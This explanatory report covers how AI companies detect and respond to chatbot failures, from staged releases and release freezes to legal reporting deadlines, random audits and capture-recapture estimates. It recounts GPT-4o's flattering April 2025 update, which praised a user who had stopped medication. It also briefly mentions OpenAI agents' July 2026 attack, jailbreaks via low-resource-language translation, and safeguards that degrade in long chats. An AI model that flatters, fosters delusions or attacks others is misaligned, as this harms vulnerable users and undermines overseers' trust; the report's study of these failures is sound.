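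*C* depends on the action. Showing a user the number of a crisis line does almost no harm if the flag was wrong, so software can do it immediately. In late 2025, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude that brings up a banner of crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide. Sending the police by mistake can do far more harm. When Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts by people who might be suicidal, trained staff read the posts before contacting emergency services. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people, though that figure doesn't show how many were in real danger. In November 2025, Character.AI avoided some of these choices by barring users under 18, many of whom had presumably been chatting late at night, from open-ended chats with its characters.

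Notices to parents and friends fall between these extremes, so a company could combine the two approaches with a timer. A reviewer would have an hour to read the case. If nobody had read it by then, the software would send a cautious message asking the parent or friend to check in and explaining that no person had reviewed the case yet. With the lone reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, nearly three in ten notices would go out this way, compared with about one in 50 with four reviewers sharing a queue. The company would then have a strong reason to staff nights and smaller languages properly, because every gap would produce unreviewed messages that parents could see and count.

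## Catching failures before or during release

Many emergencies begin with a change the company itself made. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists new software as the trigger for 37% of the company's outages between 2010 and 2017, and new settings for another 31%. Catching every bad change in time would have prevented roughly two in three of these outages.

The share is probably lower for a chatbot company, because scammers and people in crisis use the product whether or not it has just been updated. No AI company appears to have published a similar breakdown.

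### How a staged release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a form of staged release called "canarying." A company sends a small share of its traffic to the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two. In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, so releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits failures to 1% of all requests. Engineers have to look at the two groups separately, because a 1% overall failure rate can be mistaken for normal variation.

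The first stage of a release reaches few users, and engineers watch for crashes and failed requests, the clearest signs of trouble. If the new version passes, they give it to more users, which provides more data for judging subtler measures.

Software can run these comparisons and act on them. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every change to Meta's code and settings at each stage. If the updated machines do much worse than the unchanged ones, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the previous version, while others pause and alert the on-call engineer. Both sets of machines run at the same time, so a normal evening rush affects both and doesn't look like a fault.

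A company that relies on complaints finds a fault more slowly when fewer people have the new version, whereas Google's example assumes that engineers find it equally fast. With a reporting rate of 1% and a threshold of five reports, about 500 people encounter the fault before the company reaches the threshold, whether it releases the new version to everyone or to 5% of users. The smaller release takes 20 times as long to get there. For a fault that would affect 100 people an hour in a worldwide release, that is about four days instead of five hours.

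The benefit comes afterward. If the rollback takes 24 hours, another 2,400 people encounter the fault in a full release, but only 120 in the small one. Staged release helps even more when people report late. In the earlier example, where complaints arrive three weeks after the harm, the small release would cut the number of people affected from about 50,000 to about 3,000.

### Do staged releases prevent incidents?

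Some of the best published figures come from *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Over eight months, the system caught 155 critical failures early in the rollout of updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and no bad update of this kind caused a serious outage. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that staged release blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at that company in the third quarter of 2025.

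The companies reported these counts about their own systems, and the counts don't show how many of the blocked releases would have caused outages. KL and colleagues give no count for Meta. Still, Azure tests its updates before release, so its 155 failures suggest that testing misses a lot.

False alarms are the main burden of running checks. Engineers at Meta stopped investigating checks that failed too often when nothing was wrong. Over a year, the company cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data before using it.

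### Holding changes before weekends and holidays

During a release freeze, a company holds back changes because few engineers are available or because an outage would do unusual damage. A freeze should stop changes like the one xAI made around the July 4 weekend of 2025, when it changed what Grok could say about politics.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta's weekend code freezes mainly delay outages until weekdays. The delay is still useful because staff are at work to fix a fault that appears at 10 a.m. on Monday. A freeze therefore improves coverage without anyone working a weekend.

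A complete freeze also blocks many harmless changes. At Amazon's Prime Video, freezes during live events block every change, although only about 5% of past changes caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). To avoid this, Meta scores each change for risk, based on factors such as how many files it touches and whether those files have caused problems before, and holds only the riskiest.

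Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested this scoring on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused serious faults. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes, as Meta does on weekends, would have stopped 18.7% of the faults and delayed about 160 changes for each fault stopped. Holding back the riskiest half would have stopped 84.6%. A language model trained on past changes would have stopped 26.2% at the 5% setting.

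Over the winter holidays of 2023, Meta held back 16% of changes. It released 42% more changes than during the previous winter's freeze and had 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. Other things may also have improved that year, and because the comparison is between two kinds of freeze, it doesn't show what would have happened without a freeze. Mockus and colleagues found little other research on the subject.

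An AI company can't easily copy the risk scores. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on about 855,000 changes, of which 1,981 had caused serious faults, while OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. With so few past updates to learn from, it makes sense to treat every such update as risky and release it early in the week. One hidden fault at Azure took more than 32 hours to show up. If a fault like that were released at 9 a.m. on a Friday, it would show up after 5 p.m. on Saturday, whereas a Monday release would bring it to light on Tuesday evening.

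### What 3,000 early users can show

If a fault harms a share *p* of users, the chance that it harms none of *n* early users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the *n* users is harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

| Early users, none harmed | Highest plausible rate | People harmed among 500 million |
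|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5,000 |
| 5 million | 0.00006% | 300 |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a trial with 1% of them would have included five million people. A company with that many users can find enough early users for most purposes.

But the rule assumes that someone would notice each case of harm. If only 1% of harmed users complain, receiving no complaints from 3,000 users is no more informative than finding no harm in a careful check of 30, and the true rate of harm could be as high as 10%.

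Some harms also occur at a low rate whatever the chatbot does, so the company has to detect an increase above that rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.10%, a company would need about 150,000 people in each group it compares and a reliable way to recognize the signs.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

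OpenAI's small trial of its flattering version of GPT-4o made the update look better than it was.

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

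OpenAI then tested several candidate versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH was too eager to keep people talking and praised them too much. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI trusted the trial and released HH anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

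Altman announced on Friday, April 25, that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality." Users soon posted ChatGPT replies that suggested otherwise. Georgetown Law collected several, including one praising a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick." When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

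On Monday, teams held an impromptu meeting in San Francisco and traced the problem to how heavily they had weighted conversations that users liked. They restored the late March version, even though it also flattered users, to keep its gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with personality, deception or made-up facts can now block a launch even when user trials look good. The company promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testers, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI had been able to verify the fixes.

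### Where the five days went

OpenAI has not published exact hours, but its accounts and Altman's posts give a rough timeline. Altman wrote on Tuesday that the rollback had started "last night", was complete for free users and would reach paying users later, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
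| Thursday's first release to Sunday, when the fault was clear | About three days | No test for flattery; staff weighing feedback over a weekend |
| Sunday to the new instructions late that night | Less than a day | Choosing and making a quick fix |
| Late Sunday to the start of the rollback, apparently Monday evening | Less than a day | Finding the cause and preparing the rollback |
| The rollback itself | About 24 hours | Switching versions without causing new faults |

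A good test for flattery, or a decision to trust the testers, could have prevented all five days of the flattering model's use. The weekend can account for two of those days at most, and probably less. OpenAI staff worked on both weekend days, though the company may have been short of people who could make a decision. If the rollout had finished on a Tuesday, OpenAI might have recognized the fault a day sooner. The model was still in use for much or all of Monday, an ordinary working day.

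### Crashes are easier to measure than compliments

Crashes are a good trigger for automatic rollback because software can count them within minutes, they are clearly bad, and the old version usually had fewer. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of an update.

HH's flattery had none of these advantages. An automatic rule based on users' preferences and daily visits would have approved the update even faster.

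A company could instead have a model score a sample of replies for flattery and compare the new version with the old. That would help catch a sudden change but could miss a gradual one. If each of five updates makes a chatbot 10% more flattering than the version before, none would set off an alarm set at 15%, but together they would make it 61% more flattering. Google recommends using fixed standards alongside comparisons, which would catch the gradual change and show whether the old version is worth going back to.

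Adding more checks creates more false alarms. With 12 independent checks, each wrongly failing 1% of good releases, 11% of good releases would fail at least one check. If the company ran the same 12 checks separately in 24 languages, 94% would. For changes of tone, it is therefore better for a failed check to pause the release and call someone who can read the replies.

OpenAI's newer method replays past conversations with a new model before release, which can help that person know what to expect. The company now uses it in its safety reviews, according to Williams and colleagues. After release, staff can repeat the measurement on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. AlgeriaTech reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common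 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is little better than chance.

### Faults that take weeks to appear

Replaying conversations is less useful for harm that builds up slowly. The new model writes a reply to a conversation that an older model shaped, so the test can't show how a person and the new model would influence each other over three weeks.

In its first account of the April update, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In August 2025, after the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That fall, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who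 directs the Stanford lab, said it still could not detect harmful patterns across a long conversation.

A company could keep a random group of users on the old version for a month after a release and compare their long conversations with those of users on the new version. Azure's system checks for hidden software faults in a similar way, with a slower analysis that covers 30 days. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart on average, which would have left time for a month-long comparison. But people using the new version would still be exposed to any failures while the company waited for results, so releasing it to a smaller group first would be safer.

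### Testing in more than one language

A company learns little from early users about languages that few of them write. If 0.5% of users write in Tamil, a random group of 3,000 early users includes about 15 who do. Even if none of the 15 is harmed, the rate of harm among all Tamil users could still be as high as 18%.

The company could include 3,000 Tamil users by enlarging the random group to 600,000 or by inviting them directly. Reading one conversation from each of them, at one minute per conversation, would take 50 hours. Doing this in 50 languages would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people for a month. That is a modest amount of work for a major release, and much less than staffing all those languages around the clock.

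A model's safeguards are likely to work better in some languages than in others. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of those languages for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Current models are very different, but the problem may remain. In 2025, a group of government AI safety institutes led by Singapore's tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that safe behavior varied by language.

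Both projects tested models that were already public and focused on harmful requests. Tone is harder to test this way, because a compliment that sounds absurd in one language may be ordinary politeness in another. A fluent tester could judge the tone by talking with the model for an afternoon, much as OpenAI's testers did before the April update. OpenAI has not disclosed which languages those testers used.

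## Legal deadlines and staffing duties

No major law appears to require an AI company to disclose which languages its reviewers read, or to keep anyone on duty at night. Laws more often set deadlines, giving companies hours to remove harmful material or days to report an incident to the authorities. A few rules make companies publish facts about their moderation staff, and British codes come closest to calling for adequate staffing.

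### Hours to remove something

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, is among the strictest such laws. Companies must take down a terrorist post within one hour of a national authority's order, at any time of day. Companies that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. The regulation's preamble adds that companies exposed to such material should be reachable at any time, which is about as close as EU law comes to requiring overnight staffing.

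In February 2026, India cut the time allowed for obeying a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images shared without consent, including fakes made with AI. A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this deadline on May 19, 2026. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the agency's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published that September, asks victims to name platforms that missed the deadline.

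Each deadline implies a minimum level of staffing. Under a 48-hour limit, if an office opens from 9 to 5 on weekdays, a request that arrives between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday expires before anyone returns. That is about one request in ten, if they arrive evenly through the week. One person clearing the queue at noon on Sunday would prevent this. A three-hour limit requires checking at least every three hours, day and night, and a one-hour limit is hardly possible to meet without somebody on call or software that acts alone.

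These laws don't cover most of what goes wrong in a private chat. The terrorism regulation covers material that a company stores for users and spreads to the public. According to a warning letter from the FTC (2026), the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to services that primarily provide a forum for users' content, or that publish or host nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. ChatGPT seems to fit neither description, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act doesn't define "primarily." The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 companies, including X, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. X would have to remove a fake intimate image that Grok posted there if the victim asked, but the victim would probably never know to ask if someone made the same image in a private chat and kept it.

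### Removing without reading

Short deadlines can also push companies to remove content without assessing it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the request is wrong. If a wrongful removal cost the platform $10 in lost business and every missed removal brought the full penalty, the platform would save money by removing anything with more than a 1 in 5,300 chance of being a valid case. Even if the FTC punished only one miss in 100, that threshold would be about 2%.

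For a real intimate image, that bias is defensible, but people may also use false requests to take down lawful pictures. Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* reports critics' fears of a free speech disaster. France's Constitutional Council raised a similar concern in 2020, when it struck down most of a law that would have given platforms one hour to remove some content and 24 hours to remove hate speech. It found that the law would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts.

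Germany's experience is less alarming. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours from a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts, and usually a week to remove other illegal posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €50 million and notes that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely superseded the law in 2024. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, so the platforms were not simply deleting everything reported. The figures don't show how many removals were mistakes or what a three-hour limit would have done.

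### Days to report an incident

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for other cases. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, most of which had been due to apply from August 2026.

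The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice sets the deadline at two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The code applies to the models behind chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

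Numeric deadlines are useful because companies interpret "without undue delay" very differently. The DSA uses the same phrase for logging moderation decisions in an EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the median delay was almost zero at LinkedIn, 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced "frontier" models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York adopted California's definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

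California's definition still leaves out most chatbot failures. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers stolen model weights or a loss of control if someone is hurt, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in 10,000 people, one at a time, would probably not qualify. Even the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not qualify, because nobody was physically hurt and the deception clause excludes behavior in a test designed to elicit it.

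### What starts the clock

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | 1 hour | An authority's order arrives |
| India's rules for platforms | 2 or 3 hours | A complaint or an official order arrives |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | A valid request arrives |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
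| EU code for general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days or 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

All of these deadlines start only after somebody notices the problem, so they can shorten the time between discovery and a report but have no effect on incidents that nobody notices. The removal rules rely on an outsider to notice, while the incident rules rely mainly on the company.

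OpenAI's agents began their main attack on July 8, and OpenAI found evidence of its own role on July 20. If the incident had been reportable in California, a 15-day limit starting from that discovery would have ended on August 4, almost four weeks after the attack began. If OpenAI had not found the evidence until September, the deadline would have fallen in September or October.

The rules may even reward a company for monitoring poorly. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable incidents a year. One notices 10 and the other notices 80, and both report what they notice on time. The company that monitors better has to investigate and write up eight times as many incidents, gives more evidence to anyone who sues it, and looks eight times as dangerous in the official figures.

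Nobody seems to have shown that a reporting law made an AI company search less for faults. Companies have other reasons to search, since an undetected fault can lead to a scandal or a lawsuit.

The wording that defines when a deadline starts also matters. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the deadline also started when a developer learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. That makes it harder to leave an awkward alert unexamined. OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the company's own agents 11 days before the main attack and decided the test could continue. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a regulator could at least ask what those staff knew.

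### Making companies look

Some duties apply before a company knows anything is wrong. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their products perform in use. The code for general-purpose models suggests searching police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and asks companies to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report problems. The code addresses the awareness problem more directly than any of the other rules, though it leaves companies much freedom over how hard to search.

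California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made in the past year. They don't have to report how many users their software missed, so a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the classifier works poorly.

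The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the DSA's reporting template, requires companies to publish a measure of how much illegal or rule-breaking material people were exposed to, such as its share of all views. A company can't calculate this from only the cases it caught, so it has to sample the rest. Companies answer in a free-text field limited to 5,000 characters, so their answers may be vague. The requirement applies to search engines as well as platforms.

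Incident reports could reveal more about coverage with little extra effort. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form has separate fields for the dates an incident started, ended and was detected. A regulator could work out the time to detection from the start and detection dates. However, the form doesn't define the dates, and "end" could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. If the form also had fields for the hour, the language and the first signal, regulators could see whether companies find faults more slowly at certain times or in certain languages, such as on Sundays or in Estonian.

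Outsiders can trigger some of the deadlines themselves. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to accept reports from the public. The DSA requires online services to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. A similar rule might have helped Allan Brooks, who got past an automated screener but then received generic advice. He lived in Canada, where the DSA doesn't apply.

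A company can also weaken such a duty by hiding the reporting form. In the first half of 2018, Facebook counted 1,704 items reported under Germany's law, while YouTube counted about 215,000. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million the following year, partly because its form was too hard to find.

Formal notices still prompt only a small share of moderation. The totals that Trujillo and colleagues compiled for eight social networks in late 2025 include about 1.2 million actions after outside legal notices, compared with almost 800 million that the platforms classed as their own initiative. Only about 3,500 actions followed notices from "trusted flaggers," expert groups whose reports get priority. The counts are unreliable, since Snapchat listed 2,961 actions after ordinary legal notices in its report but nearly 1.8 million in the EU database.

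A duty to monitor also reduces users' privacy. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or send, but companies may still search voluntarily without losing their legal protection. Sidhu and colleagues treat the balance between full records and privacy as an open problem, because attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Sampling is a reasonable compromise because a company can estimate how common a fault is without having staff read everyone's conversations.

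### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

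That label appears to exempt OpenAI from publishing the staffing table. The law's text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires only very large online platforms (VLOPs), not search engines, to break down their moderators by language. The template marks those rows "Only for VLOPs." Article 42's wording doesn't support the claim in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) that the duty also covers search engines. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, will have to publish the table.

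Grok's position is different because it is part of X, which is already a very large platform. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission thinks large AI models could fall under the DSA if they are built into a service it has already designated.

Even a platform's table has no field for hours or shifts. It gives the median time the platform takes to act on notices, which can hide weekend delays. If most notices came on weekdays, a platform that answered every weekday notice in two hours and every weekend notice in 50 hours would report a median of two hours. The table also omits Arabic, Turkish and other widely used languages that are not official in the EU.

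OpenAI's new duty to assess risks could fill some of these gaps. The duty applies even if the company hasn't noticed an incident, and the DSA requires companies to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects," which need not be limited to official languages. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI how well ChatGPT's safeguards work in Turkish and who reads the conversations they flag.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but much ChatGPT use involves no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagreed, the assessment might not cover a delusion that grew over three weeks of conversation.

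Companies have up to three months after receiving an audit to publish their risk assessments, and may remove confidential parts. The first platforms took about 19 months from designation to publication. At that pace, OpenAI's assessment would appear around the spring of 2028.

### A duty to have enough staff

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to regulating staffing directly. Under codes in force since March 2025, Ofcom recommends that large or risky services set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation and provide the resources to meet them. Services should also plan for surges after outside events and consider which languages their British users need. These could include Urdu or Punjabi, since the codes have no list of official languages.

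Ofcom's codes set no minimum number of reviewers or hours, and a company may use other measures if it can show that they meet its legal duties. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed a firmer rule for livestreaming that would require human moderators to be available whenever users can stream. A service that allows streaming at any time would therefore need moderators around the clock, which takes about five people for each position.

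Ofcom has said that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search several websites. A purely private companion chatbot could fall outside it. In February 2026 the British government announced plans to close that gap.

### Do rules change who is on duty?

Germany's 2017 law is the best-known example of a law changing staffing. Facebook expanded its moderation in Germany around the time the law took effect, and a British parliamentary committee later noted that one in six of the company's moderators worked there. The law combined a short deadline, large fines and a requirement to offer complaint handlers training and support in German, which gave companies several reasons to hire. But Facebook was hiring moderators worldwide at the time, and those working in Germany were not necessarily all reading German posts.

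Evidence that disclosure alone has this effect is weaker. Between its reports of fall 2023 and spring 2024, X cut its moderation team by almost 20% and the number of EU languages it covered from 11 to seven. The published figures prompted the European Commission to demand details that May. By late 2025 X listed nine languages. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading account checkmarks and failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data, not for its staffing.

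Among other platforms under the same law, Snapchat reported more Danish speakers and TikTok reported fewer. The duty took effect for the first group of platforms at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group to show what they would have done without it.

Reddit and Roblox offer a better test. Researchers could ask both companies how many moderators they had for each language before August 2026, then compare the answers with the tables they publish from 2027. OpenAI could supply the same figures voluntarily, because the template's instructions encourage companies to publish more than the minimum.

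## Estimating what nobody reported

An incident log contains only the failures that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, a company can read a random sample of conversations, survey its users, plant test cases, or compare two separate lists of incidents.

### Reading a random sample

In a random audit, reviewers read conversations picked by chance, whether or not anyone complained or a classifier flagged them. If they find a fault in 20 of 10,000 conversations, it probably affects about 0.2% of all conversations, including those where the user noticed nothing wrong.

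Audits can find far more than reports do. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) draws on a review in which nurses and physicians examined 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 cases in which care had harmed a patient. Only 18 of these (3.6%) appeared in any of the hospitals' systems for complaints, legal claims and staff reports. Those systems had received more than 9,000 usable reports that year, so reporting systems can take in many reports and still miss nearly everything an audit finds. The sample deliberately included many patients who had died, so the 3.6% isn't a rate for all patients.

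The best-known estimates for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its weekly estimates were 0.07% for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for unusual attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

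Possible signs of psychosis or mania are even rarer among messages. OpenAI found them in about one in 10,000. To estimate a share that small to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find roughly 100 cases, which means reading about a million messages. At one minute each, that would take eight people a year.

Software can do the reading, but its errors matter a great deal when the problem is rare. The measured share is:

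measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the software that produced the 0.07% caught 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy ones. The true share would be about 0.02%, or 180,000 people. If it flagged no healthy users but caught only half of the affected ones, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially. It did not publish the sample size, the error rates or a breakdown by language, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

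Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has published much more about its method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that has run daily for more than a year. It estimates what share of the posts people viewed broke a given rule. Posts with many views or a high risk score are more likely to enter the sample, and the calculation gives them less weight to correct for this. If a risky post is ten times as likely to be picked, it counts a tenth as much. The sampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, and the weighting kept the estimate unbiased.

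A language model labels the posts, and people check some of its work. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the rule, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. An on-call employee is paged when a change is larger. The team is initially suspicious of a sudden rise, because false positives push the estimate up.

The results from Pinterest's sample correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports alone would have given Pinterest a poor picture of the problem. The sample can also show differences between viewers' countries, though less precisely for small countries. Pinterest keeps the actual levels for sensitive rules confidential.

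A chatbot company would find daily audits harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports live measurements from small trials of two new models. One model seemed to handle emotional reliance slightly worse than its predecessor, but the error bars were too wide to confirm this. Reviewers can also miss harm if they read each chat separately. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that make sense only across several conversations. It reports better results on internal tests but doesn't update the October 2025 shares.

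Audits also reduce users' privacy somewhat, since most of the people whose chats reviewers read did nothing to prompt a review. Cox reported that the chats contractors read for OpenAI can include sensitive personal information. Excluding users who object protects their privacy, but the sample then represents only the users who don't object.

### Asking users

A survey can find harm that doesn't show up in a conversation. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, an auditor can read the advice but can't see whether the person followed it and fell ill.

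Surveys depend on people recognizing what happened to them, remembering it and answering honestly. Someone who still believes a delusion they got from a chatbot would report a wonderful experience. A company that surveys only its current users also misses people who were hurt and left, so it should recruit some respondents elsewhere and include users' relatives.

When a harm is rare, mistaken survey reports of it can outnumber real ones. Suppose a fault harmed 0.1% of users, and 1% of everyone else reports harm by accident or because they misunderstand the question. In a survey of 10,000 users, about ten reports would be real and 100 would be mistaken. Asking what happened, and asking permission to read the conversation, would remove many of the mistakes. Asking whether people told the company also gives an estimate of the reporting rate.

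### Planting known cases

Audits and surveys can show how common a failure is, but they are a slow way to learn how long a company takes to respond. Testers can measure that by submitting a case that should produce a known response and timing how long it takes. This method assumes that the test case looks real and that the company handles it like any other.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the tests in which alerts failed to reach parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers in crisis and linked each to a parent's account. One character was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

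Two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks of crisis-related prompts, produced four alerts. Two alerts came within an hour of testing on the topic, but the others came three hours and three days after the first serious message. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

Another explanation from OpenAI was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the new accounts for longer than that and others for less, and stood by its interpretation. If 12 suitable accounts produced no alerts, the true share of such crises that lead to an alert could still plausibly be as high as 22%. If only six had been linked long enough, it could be as high as 39%.

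Testers ran all their tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results can't show whether alerts work worse in other countries. A three-day delay could come from a weekend, a backlog or software that waits for more evidence. Even a small test could show whether weekends cause such delays. If 18 of 20 alerts arrived within an hour on Tuesdays but only 10 of 20 did on Sundays, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

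When Common Sense Media tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. This suggests that a much faster response than ChatGPT's is possible, at least for services with far fewer users.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of incidents.

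Suppose that user reports reveal 60 incidents and random audits reveal 50, with 10 on both lists. The reports caught 10 of the auditors' 50, or 20%. If reports catch 20% of all incidents, then 60 is a fifth of the total, and there were about 300:

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The two lists together contain 100 different incidents, so about 200 were missed.

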